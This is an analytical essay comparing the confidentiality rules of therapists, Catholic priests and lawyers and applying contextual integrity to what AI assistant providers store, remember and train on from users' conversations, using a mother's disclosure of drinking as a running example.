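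The duty to warn began with a killing in Berkeley. According to Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar. They detained him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

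In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The therapist may disclose only what is necessary to avert the danger, and must do so discreetly.

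Psychiatric associations objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority did not dispute that violence is hard to predict, but considered some unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for saving lives. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that these therapists could be liable because they had predicted the killing, but he did not think others should be liable for failing to predict one. Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hold back, leading to more violence.

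Buckner and Firestone (2000), in *Where the Public Peril Begins*, recall that many observers at first thought other states were unlikely to follow the decision. Many states did, though not all in the same form. California itself later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1999 that therapists have no duty to warn a victim, and state law permits them to tell the police or medical staff but does not require it.

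Even after a therapist warns a potential victim, the privilege may still keep the therapist's notes out of court. Some federal courts recognize an exception for dangerous patients, but others, as *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege* explains, hold that a duty to warn is different from permission to testify. The second position makes sense because a warning prevents an injury, while testimony months later usually serves to punish the patient or compensate somebody. The reason for one flow of information does not automatically justify the other.

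### Clergy

The Catholic seal of confession is the strictest of these rules. In 1215 the Church's Fourth Lateran Council ruled that any priest who revealed a confession would be removed from office and do penance in a monastery for life. The Church's current Code of Canon Law forbids a confessor to betray a penitent "in any manner and for any reason".

The seal also restricts how a priest may treat what he hears in confession. According to church testimony recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he may not raise the confession outside the sacrament, even with the penitent, and he must try not to remember it. The penitent can't release him from the seal. A priest who directly breaks it is automatically excommunicated.

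Canon law separately forbids a confessor to use what he has heard to the penitent's detriment, even when nobody could discover how he knew. A priest in authority may not use it in governing others either. If a parish driver confesses to drinking, the priest who manages the drivers can't take him off the rota because of it. Few rules distinguish so completely between using information and disclosing it, and this one can seriously harm people who took no part in the confession.

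Civil law in the United States protects confession mainly through privilege. In 1813 a New York court refused to make a priest, Anthony Kohlmann, name the person who had returned stolen goods through him. Every state now has some form of clergy privilege, and it generally extends to faiths other than Catholicism. The statutes differ over whether the privilege belongs to the penitent, the minister or both. Washington's statute covers a "confession or sacred confidence" made to clergy in their professional role and in the course of their church's discipline, so a conversation over coffee after a service may not be protected.

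#### Washington's reporting law

The strongest challenge to the seal of confession comes from child-abuse reporting, since a priest may learn of abuse that nobody else can stop. Many states require clergy to report abuse but exempt what they learn in confession. California is one of them, according to the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Clergy as Mandatory Reporters of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023).

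In May 2025, Washington State passed Senate Bill 5375, which made clergy mandatory reporters with no exception for confession. Catholic bishops and priests sued, saying they would accept criminal penalties rather than comply. A co-sponsor had said that where religious rules conflict with state law, "I believe they can change their rules".

Judge David Estudillo of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington blocked the law as it applied to Catholic confession on 18 July, nine days before it was due to take effect. Nobody disputed the state's interest in protecting children, but at around the same time the legislature had exempted lawyers employed by universities, and their staff, from reporting what they learned while representing clients. A child is in as much danger when a lawyer keeps quiet as when a priest does, so the state had treated religious activity worse than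 comparable secular activity. That triggered strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means available. About 25 other states already required clergy to report while exempting the confessional.

The parties then settled. On 14 October the judge signed the *Stipulated Motion to Enter Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment* (2025), which permanently bars state and county officials from enforcing the reporting duty for confession or any other communication that the clergy privilege covers. Clergy must still report abuse they learn about in other ways, as the Washington State Office of the Attorney General emphasized.

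The outcome protects confession in Washington, but it does not establish a constitutional right to keep confessions secret everywhere. Estudillo's reasoning relied on the exemption for lawyers, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled. Texas requires anyone who suspects child abuse to report it, and expressly includes clergy and lawyers. Such a law would be easier to defend under Estudillo's reasoning because it does not single out religion, although it overrides confidentiality in more relationships.

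### Lawyers

American states write their own rules for lawyers, mostly based on the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.6*, a lawyer must not reveal anything connected with a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or an exception applies. The rule covers information from any source and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*, even facts in the public record. The duty can begin before the client hires the lawyer, once the lawyer agrees to consider taking the case.

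The rule has seven exceptions. A lawyer may disclose information:

- to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm
- to prevent a crime or fraud in which the client is using the lawyer's services and which is reasonably certain to cause others substantial financial injury
- to prevent or repair such financial injury from a crime or fraud the client furthered with the lawyer's services
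- to get legal advice about complying with the professional rules
- to pursue or defend against claims in a dispute with the client, or to answer allegations about the representation
- to comply with other law or a court order
- to check for conflicts of interest when a lawyer changes firms or a firm changes hands, within limits

The fifth exception lets a lawyer reveal confidences to recover an unpaid fee. Under the sixth, a court order can end the duty of confidentiality, and then only a privilege or similar protection keeps the information out of court.

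According to UMKC School of Law's teaching text *Model Rule 1.6*, none of these exceptions requires a lawyer to disclose information, though other rules can. As with therapists, the rules vary by state. Ohio's version, reprinted in the insurer OBLIC's *Rule 1.6* (2019), requires disclosure, even of privileged information, where a lawyer reasonably believes it necessary to comply with the rules on honesty toward courts and third parties. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 240 1.6* goes further than the ABA's rule by permitting a lawyer to disclose information to prevent the client from committing any crime.

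#### Privilege, crime-fraud and work product

Attorney-client privilege covers a smaller set of information than Rule 1.6. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If a client tells his lawyer that he ran a red light, the other side in a civil case can't make either of them repeat the conversation, but it can ask the client under oath what color the light was. The privilege survives the client's death, but the client can waive it and may lose it by sharing the advice with an outsider.

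The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when a client seeks a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer doesn't know the client's purpose. The privilege still covers a client who wants a defense for something already committed ("I forged the signature, what should I do?"), but not one who asks how to word a forged document so that the bank will accept it. A judge can privately inspect the disputed communications to decide whether the exception applies, but only after the party seeking them offers some evidence that it might.

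Work product is a separate protection for material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit, such as interview notes or a draft strategy. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) to stop one side from relying on the other's preparation instead of doing its own. It can cover an interview with a stranger, which attorney-client privilege usually can't. But it is weaker than the privilege, because an opponent can obtain factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts guard the lawyer's own thoughts much more closely. The protection is meant to keep litigation fair, so it has little to do with intimacy or trust.

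### Whether confidentiality changes what people say

Much of this law rests on the belief that people would withhold information if it might not stay confidential. The ABA's preamble, which the American Inns of Court reprint in *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, states as fact that people are more likely to seek legal advice when they know their communications will be private. The research on this is more limited than the preamble suggests, and most of it concerns health care.

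In *The Privilege Study* (1982), Daniel Shuman and Myron Weiner surveyed patients and therapists about the effects of psychotherapist privilege. They found little sign that the privilege made patients more candid. Many patients did not know whether the privilege covered them and relied on the therapist's discretion instead. This supports Scalia's doubts about privilege, but it is not evidence against the duty of confidentiality, which the same patients took for granted.

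Assurances that people hear seem to matter more. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information*, played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 California high school students. Each student heard one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Of those who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health with the doctor, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The difference in willingness to seek care again was larger (67% with a promise, 53% without). Fewer students said they would return when the promise had exceptions (62%) than when it was complete (72%). These are stated intentions, and teenagers may worry more about their parents than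 about a court.

Berlin, Malin and Dean (1991), in *Effects of Statutes Requiring Psychiatrists to Report Suspected Sexual Abuse of Children*, studied a Maryland clinic for sexual disorders before and after the state required psychiatrists to report what adult patients disclosed about abusing children. Disclosures of abuse during treatment fell from about 21 a year to none, and the clinic identified no more abused children than before. Undetected abusers also stopped coming for treatment. The drop in disclosures is unlikely to be due to chance, but this was a single clinic with no comparison group, and its patients had unusually strong reasons to fear a report.

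Griffin Edwards tested Justice Clark's prediction about *Tarasoff* in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing homicide rates across states as they adopted different rules. He estimated that laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have withheld threats, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, but comparing states doesn't show which happened. Other changes in those states could also account for some of an effect this small.

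Together, these studies suggest that a remote chance of testimony has little effect on what people disclose, but that people may stay silent when they know about a consequence and expect it. This evidence supports narrow reporting duties more strongly than it supports courtroom privilege. Comparable research on clergy and lawyers is scarce, so a court that protects confession must rely mostly on religious freedom, and the usual defense of the lawyer's privilege remains largely a plausible guess.

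### The three professions compared

The table uses the Catholic priest for clergy because the Church has the strictest rule. Ministers of other faiths may have more discretion.

| | Therapist | Priest hearing confession | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The therapist and, under HIPAA, most clinics | The priest; interpreters and anyone who overhears must also keep the secret | The lawyer, who must also supervise staff |
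| What triggers disclosure | Suspected child abuse; in many states, a serious threat to another person; a court order if no privilege applies | Nothing, under canon law | Usually optional: likely death or serious injury, some frauds, disputes with the client. Sometimes mandatory: court orders, honesty toward a court |
| To whom | Child welfare officials, police or the person in danger | Nobody | Someone able to prevent the harm, or the court |
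| Who can waive | The patient | Nobody under canon law; the holder of the privilege under state law | The client |
| Secondary uses allowed | Ordinary files: billing and running the clinic, but generally no marketing or sale without authorization. Psychotherapy notes: much less | None to the penitent's detriment, and none in governing others | None to the client's disadvantage without informed consent |
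| Penalty for breach | Loss of licence, lawsuits, fines under HIPAA | Automatic excommunication for a direct breach | Professional discipline up to disbarment, lawsuits |

All three professions restrict use as well as disclosure, which supports Anupam Datta's case for adding use to the parameters of contextual integrity. A lawyer who learns that a client plans to buy a building can't use that knowledge to outbid her, even if he tells no one. The D.C. Bar forbids using a client's secrets to benefit the lawyer or a third person, whether or not the client loses anything. The protection weakens somewhat when the relationship ends. According to Bloomberg Law, the ABA's ban on disclosing a former client's information is permanent, but a lawyer may use the information if doing so would not disadvantage the former client.

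In Germany, a doctor, psychologist or lawyer who reveals a patient's or client's secret without authorization commits a crime and can go to prison for up to a year. Exploiting the secret for profit is a separate offence. In the United States, a client usually has to complain to a licensing board or sue.

### The example disclosure

Suppose the mother in the example disclosure tells a therapist, instead of an assistant, about her drinking and the drive to school. The therapist must decide whether this gives reasonable cause to believe that the child has suffered abuse or neglect. One glass of wine some hours earlier probably would not, but driving while drunk might, depending on the state's definition. Any required report goes to child welfare officials or the police, and the mother's employer is not entitled to it. *Tarasoff* probably does not apply because she hasn't threatened violence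 against anyone.

Her former husband might later demand the therapist's notes in a custody case. *Jaffee* would not help her much, since state courts decide custody and apply their own privilege statutes, which often have exceptions for child protection. Even a therapist who truthfully promised her confidentiality could not guarantee that no judge would ever read the notes.

If she tells a priest this in confession, he may urge her to get treatment and stop driving, but he can't tell anyone, even if he thinks the child is in danger. He also can't call her the next morning to ask whether she is sober. If she tells him the same thing at a parish lunch, the seal of confession does not apply, and in Washington he may have to report it.

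A lawyer would treat the drive to school as past conduct. If the client came for legal advice, the privilege covers what she said, and the ABA's rule does not permit the lawyer to report her simply for having done it. If she adds that she will drive the child again tomorrow whatever state she is in, the lawyer must judge whether death or serious injury is "reasonably certain". That standard is hard to meet because such drives usually end without a crash. Kansas sets a lower threshold and allows disclosure to prevent a crime. In Texas, if the facts amounted to abuse or neglect, the lawyer would have to report them, as a therapist would.

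## Which norms apply to an assistant that is used for everything

A conversation with an assistant can go from a pasta recipe to a relapse into drinking to a question about custody law. Somebody has to decide which context the record of that conversation belongs to before using contextual integrity to judge where it may go. Designers of earlier systems could decide this in advance, because they built each system for a particular job. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that with general-purpose models it is tempting to look for one privacy rule for everything. Of the 31 papers they read on protecting what users type, over three-quarters proposed methods meant for any use of a language model. They think no single method can suit both someone planning a marathon and an employee summarizing confidential documents.

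*Context Collapse* (2026), a study of generative AI in workplaces, finds that current systems have few ways to distinguish which of a user's social roles a piece of information belongs to. What someone says as a patient therefore mixes with what she says as an employee.

An analyst could choose the norms based on what the user is doing or what kind of service the assistant is, or could treat the assistant as a new context and work out its norms from its purposes.

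### Norms that follow the activity

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that activities such as banking, worship and job hunting keep their usual privacy norms when people do them online, rather than falling under separate rules for the internet. A bank customer can therefore expect the same confidentiality on a website as at a branch. Where an online activity has no obvious offline counterpart, Nissenbaum looks for an offline activity with the same function. People use search engines, as they use library catalogues, to learn things, so she concludes that search companies should keep search histories strictly confidential and perhaps delete them promptly, as many public libraries do with their records.

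On this view, the norms of health care apply when the mother in the example disclosure asks how to stop drinking, because she is seeking health advice. If she then asks whether she could lose custody, the norms of legal advice apply. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to health information in an assistant's memory, and calls its transfer into a setting with different norms "contextual migration." The best argument for this view is that the mother has the same reasons for wanting confidentiality whether she types to an assistant or talks to a therapist.

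The main objection is that the analyst has too much freedom in choosing the comparison. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, points out that newspapers and the Yellow Pages are public stores of knowledge too, and their norm is open access. Even the rules for libraries conflict, since the librarians' code requires confidentiality but the USA Patriot Act of 2001 let the government obtain borrowing records. A company could pick whichever comparison permits what it already does. Prégent also argues that norms get their authority from the setting where they developed, so they lose it when an analyst applies them elsewhere.

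The newspaper comparison is weaker than it looks because open access applies to what a newspaper prints, whereas a search history is information about the reader. Specifying the subject and recipient of each information flow rules out many comparisons like this one.

The assistant could still plausibly be compared to a therapist, a priest, a lawyer or a friend, any of whom the mother might have told instead. None of them could properly sell her story to an advertiser, so the analyst doesn't have to choose among them to judge that use. But they differ over danger to the child, which a therapist may have to report and a priest must keep secret. Which comparison the analyst chooses therefore matters much more for safety reports than for advertising.

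A person or some software has to sort the conversation by activity, which is a practical difficulty. The professional norms are also meant for trained and licensed listeners, and a provider's staff generally are not.

### Norms that follow the service

The second answer ignores the topic and holds the provider to the standards of a familiar service, such as a search engine, an email host or a phone company. US law forbids phone companies to intercept, disclose or use the content of calls, except as necessary to provide the service or protect their property, with further exceptions for law enforcement. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, praises this rule because looser rules might discourage intimate and political conversations.

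The advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to read a message to decide whether it deserves protection. Users also know the rule before they speak. The U.S. Supreme Court preferred a general privilege for therapy to weighing each case because patients, too, need to know in advance whether what they say is protected.

But an assistant isn't quite like any of these services. Phone companies and email hosts carry messages to other people, while the provider's own software answers the mother. A search engine is closer, but its standards are in dispute. Adopting search companies' current practices as the standard may permit the tracking that Nissenbaum objects to, while deciding what those companies ought to do requires an argument based on the activity, like the one about libraries.

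Companies have an interest in the first reading. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies should use personal data in ways "consistent with the context" in which consumers provide it. In the debate over this proposal, some businesses took "context" to mean their technology or their business model. Nissenbaum objects that defining context by technology makes anything a system can do legitimate, and defining it by business model lets each company set its own limits. She blames the failure of Google Buzz, a social network built on Google's email service, on ignoring the many separate contexts in which people use email. People use assistants in at least as many contexts.

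Nissenbaum accepts baseline rules for all mobile apps, with further norms for each app's social function, so the fitness tracker Fitbit would handle data differently from Uber. For assistants, a rule like the one for phone companies could protect every conversation, and the norms of health care or legal advice could be added where the activity is clear. Using both is better than using either alone, because a conversation matched to the wrong norms would still have basic protection.

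### The assistant as a new context

The third answer starts from how little an assistant resembles earlier kinds of confidant. An assistant discusses any subject at any hour, and its provider can keep every word. The mother might have told a friend about the recipe, a therapist about the relapse and a lawyer about custody, but the provider has all three in one record. Prégent argues that when a technology disrupts a setting's norms and values, contextual integrity can be used to judge it only after new ones have settled.

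When an activity has no precedent, Nissenbaum recommends deriving its norms from its purpose. Her example is a politician's website where citizens can comment, and where no established rule covers the digital traces they leave. The campaign might benefit from collecting those traces, but the site's purpose is frank political discussion, and people become guarded when they expect to be monitored. Similarly, an assistant's purpose is to help its user, and it can't help the mother much if she lies about how much she drinks.

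A provider could reply that the assistant also exists to train better models or earn advertising revenue. Nissenbaum answers a similar argument about websites by citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that people pay private hospitals and schools but still judge them by the standards of medicine and education. How a provider makes money therefore doesn't determine what the conversation is for.

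It is also risky to exaggerate how new assistants are. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), people who treat AI as new ethical ground may neglect the norms that already exist where it is used. The mother's worries about her child, her licence and her reputation are all familiar.

Prégent worries that a harmful practice could match a badly chosen comparison and so never get a full evaluation. Nissenbaum's procedure partly addresses this because it also requires a full evaluation when no norm covers a flow of information, so an analyst who doubts the comparison can treat the case as a gap in the norms. People can still disagree about a context's purposes. As Prégent notes, following the sociologist James Rule, one could describe American health care as serving efficiency and faster drug approval instead of the relief of suffering. Nissenbaum replied in 2019 that rival theories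 of privacy do no better when no established norms can be found, which is fair but doesn't help anyone decide a case.

The third answer is most useful for what older norms don't cover, such as the combined record of a person's health, legal and family problems, but it is a poor reason to discard the older norms that do apply.

### What human-like AI changes

Register and colleagues describe in detail what is new about confiding in AI. Their privacy framework traces how features of the technology and people's psychological habits together change the flow of information, and how those changes affect what people value about privacy.

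The framework lists six properties of AI agents:

- human-like features, such as fluent conversation
- "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users
- a growing capacity to observe people and draw inferences about them
- the difficulty of deleting what a model has learned
- unpredictable behavior
- access by third parties, such as the provider

The first property is the distinctive one, because it leads people to treat software somewhat as they treat each other. Register and colleagues describe four psychological patterns that affect disclosure. Three tend to increase it: people tire of managing their privacy, attribute human qualities to software, and develop habits of rapport and reciprocity with it. The fourth, discomfort with human-like machines, can reduce it. Because these patterns conflict, Register and colleagues treat their predictions as tentative.

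They identify four ways AI can disrupt established flows: by collecting new types of information, passing it to third parties, being a new kind of recipient, or following new transmission principles. Their main example is an AI psychotherapist. It might infer a client's mental state from her face and voice, including things she didn't choose to reveal. It might lack the empathy that was part of her reason for speaking. It might also be more or less ready than a human therapist to report a danger, which could break confidences needlessly or leave people unprotected. A client who couldn't tell which to expect might hold back.

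Register and colleagues assess such changes against eight values. The table applies each to the mother's disclosure.

| Value | What is at stake for the mother |
|---|---|
| How others interpret her | Someone who reads the chat may see her only as a drunk driver |
| How she interprets herself | Knowing that someone has read it may deepen her shame |
| Self-expression | She may say less if she expects a reader |
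| Relationships | Her sister may learn of the relapse from someone else |
| Autonomy | She can't choose whom to tell, or when |
| Security | An employer or insurer may act against her |
| The purposes of the context | She may get worse help if she hides how much she drinks |
| The public interest | Other parents may be afraid to seek help |

The framework also allows for benefits. If software can't understand a disclosure as a person does, and the provider keeps the record secure, an assistant could offer what Register and colleagues call "accessless" care, which no human therapist can. They reach no overall verdict on AI agents and don't rank the eight values, so the framework helps an analyst notice effects but not weigh them against each other.

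Users seem to have clearer norms for the human-like part of an assistant than for the company behind it. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how disabled people reason about disclosing information to assistants, participants described detailed norms for the assistant as a recipient but fewer, more general ones for the platform.

### Jokes, fiction and other people's secrets

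A user might joke that she did the school run "on three martinis", and her friends would know not to repeat this as fact. If protection depends on the activity, the software has to recognize the joke, and a mistake could attach a false label such as "drunk driver" to her account. A rule for the whole service protects her even if the software fails to recognize the joke. Reasoning from the assistant's purposes gives much the same result, since people can't talk naturally if they have to mark every joke.

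Fiction is harder because people sometimes use it to confess. A novelist might ask for help with a scene in which a mother drives her son to school drunk. Under the norms of writing and editing, an editor would keep the draft private and not report it to the police. But another user might present her own experience as a story, and neither software nor a human editor could reliably tell the difference. A rule for the whole service keeps both texts confidential but leaves open when a provider may make an exception. The purpose of helping people write suggests that the provider should need stronger evidence before using a text in ways that could do more harm. Guessing wrong about which writing tip to show does little harm, but wrongly reporting a user to the police could be disastrous.

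In the third case, the mother tells her sister about the relapse, and the sister asks an assistant how to help. The mother spoke in confidence, but the assistant's provider now has her secret. It is usually acceptable to ask a therapist for advice about a relative, partly because the therapist will keep it confidential. If the norms follow the activity, the sister's request is acceptable only if the provider also keeps the secret confidential. If the provider uses it for something else, the sister has broken a confidence without meaning to. Treating the provider like an email host avoids this problem, as long as the host doesn't examine or use the contents of messages. Norms for a new context built around the user's purposes could easily fail to protect the mother, because she isn't the user.

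How people judge the passing on of secrets depends partly on their own role. In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 169 participants scenarios in which someone shares private information with another person. Each participant took the role of sender, subject or recipient and judged nine versions of the message, which differed in how detailed and how identifying they were. When the information was about a third party, recipients were less sensitive to identifying details than senders were. Participants were more cautious about such details, and agreed less with each other, when an AI agent did the sharing. Because the scenarios involve messages between people, they are only indirect evidence about confiding in an assistant, but they suggest that leaving out the mother's name would be a sensible precaution for the sister.

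### Whether the theory favors existing practice

Any approach that starts from established norms may also preserve bad ones. If doctors in some community customarily told husbands about their wives' drinking, an assistant that did the same would match local practice. Van de Poel argues in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022) that contextual integrity may not reveal every morally relevant effect of a technology. Lisa Austin, a legal scholar whom Prégent cites, raised the related problem that once a society gets used to surveillance, the theory has no benchmark for calling it a loss of privacy.

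In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), Elizabeth O'Neill extends the theory beyond privacy and defends a "principled presumptive conservatism". She favors existing norms by default, but her procedure includes a way to re-examine them. In a later reply to van de Poel, she argues that this approach balances caution with the need for change.

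Norms can also become more protective as people come to depend on a technology. In 1928 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed police to tap phones without a warrant, and in 1967 it reversed its position. Nissenbaum attributes the change to how important phone calls had become in social life.

These replies show that people can use the theory to criticize a bad norm, but not that anyone will do so. In the example of the husbands, the assistant changes nothing that would prompt an evaluation, so somebody has to object. The providers' own practices deserve less deference. Providers have written their terms largely by themselves and within a few years, so their practices are not the settled compromise that Nissenbaum's presumption relies on.

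### Whether the terms of service settle the matter

A provider might reply that it doesn't need any of these norms because the user clicked "I agree". Consent is a transmission principle, and adults may share their secrets on whatever terms they like. This argument is strongest where no other norm exists, since the terms may then be the only record of what both sides agreed to.

Nissenbaum answers that consent is only one transmission principle among many, and that it must be consent to something specific. A mortgage applicant, for example, signs a waiver that lets the bank obtain a credit report from a credit bureau. The waiver identifies who will send what to whom. A user who agrees to let a company use their data to "improve its services" has agreed to something much vaguer. Privacy codes often limit companies to their stated purposes, but this limit means little if a company can state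 any purpose it likes.

Privacy policies face what Nissenbaum calls the transparency paradox. A policy that describes every flow of information is too long for people to understand, and a short one leaves out details that matter, so better drafting doesn't solve the problem. The exception is a company with a simple practice, such as sharing conversations with nobody and destroying them after each session, which it can describe in one sentence.

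Nissenbaum argues that when patients consent to operations they barely understand, they are trusting the system behind the consent form, including years of medical training, licensing boards and professional codes. Online agreements have little of this behind them, so the medical example is weak support for accepting incomplete understanding online.

The mother's agreement also can't settle what happens to information about her child. But consent has a proper role within the limits that other norms set. Nissenbaum conceded in 2011 that notice and consent might be the best available approach until stronger safeguards developed.

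### Four questions for any secondary use

For practical purposes, four questions cover most of what Nissenbaum's procedure requires:

1. Would the speaker's confidant in that role have passed this on?
2. Does the use serve the purpose for which the person spoke?
3. Who gains, and who bears the harm?
4. Would people stop speaking if they knew?

The first question compares the use with established norms. If several roles fit, the analyst should try each one, and the answer is clear only if all of them lead to the same result. The second is about the speaker's purpose, regardless of the purposes listed in the company's policy. The third covers people who never used the assistant, such as the child. The fourth should be answered as if users knew what was happening, so that a provider can't pass by keeping them ignorant. The answer should also be realistic, since few people seem to stay silent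 because of remote consequences.

If a provider sold the mother's conversation to a life insurer, the sale would fail on all four questions. None of her possible confidants would do this, and it wouldn't help her stop drinking. The provider and the insurer would gain, while she might pay more or lose her insurance. Other drinkers who heard of it would have good reason to keep quiet.

Now suppose the provider removes the names and gives the conversation to university researchers studying relapse. A clinic might share records this way, but a priest would not. The research wouldn't help her that night, though it serves the wider purpose of treating addiction. Future patients would benefit, while she would bear the risk that someone recognizes her story. Some people would stop confiding in the assistant, and others would be glad to contribute. Because these considerations conflict, the provider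 should ask her first and tell her exactly who would receive the conversation and why.

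## Storage, memory and model training

When the mother in the example disclosure sends her message, it goes to the provider's servers, where software processes it and writes a reply, as she intended. The provider also stores the message, may use details from it in her later conversations, and may train new models on it. Contextual integrity treats each of these as a separate flow. Any control she has over them is through different settings.

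### What the provider keeps

The stored record contains more than her words. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the date and time of each request, the IP address, the type of device and its general location, along with the name, contact details and any payment information on the account. The message alone reveals that somebody drove a child to school after drinking, but these details show who she is, roughly where she was and which night she wrote it.

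ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. There are exceptions for security and legal obligations, such as a court order to preserve chats, and for chats that OpenAI has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account, which it may do when a user allows training. If the mother deletes her message a week later, a copy without her name may therefore survive. A file that ChatGPT saved separately from the chat, such as a letter from the family court that she uploaded for advice, may also survive.

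Anthropic also erases deleted chats within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?* If its safety software flags a conversation as breaking the rules, however, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. A score could therefore outlast the conversation by five years, during which nobody could check whether the software had misread a joke or a piece of fiction.

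Both companies offer a chat mode that limits what they keep or use. OpenAI doesn't use temporary chats for training or to create memories, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training. But the user has to choose the mode before she starts typing, so someone who opens an ordinary chat to plan dinner and ends up talking about her drinking doesn't get these protections. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and the ordinary rules apply.

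### Memory

Memory features let an assistant use what a person said in one conversation when it answers her in another. ChatGPT can store short notes, called saved memories, at the user's request or on its own. It can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT began using past chats in April 2025, when OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from a user's history, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

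Users don't choose most of what goes into memory. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user, and about a third of the users had health information in memory.

Removing something from ChatGPT's memory takes several steps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both, along with any other source that contains the information. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but deletes nothing. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may leave details out, so the mother couldn't use it to confirm that the record of her relapse was gone.

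#### What twelve disabled users wanted

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* reports on interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants and what the assistants do with it later. Seven welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their disabilities again, which improves access as well as convenience for someone who types slowly.

They also described disclosures turning up where they didn't belong:

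- One participant had mentioned that caregivers help in the mornings. The assistant then ended its reminders to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there.
- One did research for clients, and the assistant began attributing a client's details to the participant.
- One had set up a separate helper for dieting, but got diet advice when asking where to have dinner with a friend.

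Most of them found this annoying rather than harmful. The software developer Simon Willison had a similar experience when he asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a place name that ChatGPT had taken from his earlier chats.

The same behavior could seriously harm the mother. Suppose she is planning a school fundraiser with another parent looking at her screen, and the assistant suggests skipping the wine "given your relapse". It has revealed her relapse in a setting where she would never have disclosed it. In terms of contextual integrity, memory changed the transmission principle. She disclosed her relapse to get help that night, but the assistant treated it as a standing fact about her.

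Two participants thought a remembered detail was acceptable if it was relevant to the task. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain what it was using and why. ChatGPT now lists some of its sources below a reply, although the list may not show everything that shaped the reply. Relevance wasn't enough for every topic. The same participant didn't mind the assistant remembering skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health".

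The interviewer suggested letting users choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it. Four of the eight participants who discussed the idea rejected it. One objected that nobody can define in advance when a fact will be relevant. This is a serious problem for any system that asks for permission when users disclose something, because whether a later use is appropriate depends on the context at that later time.

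Separate memories for separate parts of life come closer to what the theory requires. One participant created this separation by hand, using one assistant for business and another for personal life. OpenAI offers a version called project-only memory, which lets chats in a project refer to each other but not to anything outside it. A sample of twelve people is too small to show how common these problems are. Many of the participants were experienced with technology, and less experienced users would probably find it harder to keep their contexts apart.

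OpenAI is more cautious about memory in its product for health organisations, where its newer memory system is off by default. It tells staff at these organisations not to enter patients' health information while using the system, because the company's HIPAA contract doesn't cover it. Someone who describes her own symptoms on a personal account has no such contract.

### Who trains on consumer chats

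The table compares the two providers' terms for consumers, with the date of each entry.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats by default | Yes (August 2026) | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off (October 2025) |
| How to opt out | Data controls or the privacy portal (August 2026) | Privacy settings (July 2026) |
| What opting out covers | New conversations (August 2026) | New and earlier conversations, but not training already under way or finished (July 2026) |
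| Retention without training | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days (November 2026) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days (July 2026) |
| Retention with training | The same, but de-identified copies can remain (November 2026) | Up to five years in de-identified form (July 2026) |
| Effect of deletion on training | Does not reach copies already de-identified (November 2026) | No future training on the chat, but existing models keep what they learned (July 2026) |
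| Chats the user rates with a thumbs up or down | May train models even after opting out (August 2026) | Stored for up to five years; may train models (August 2026) |
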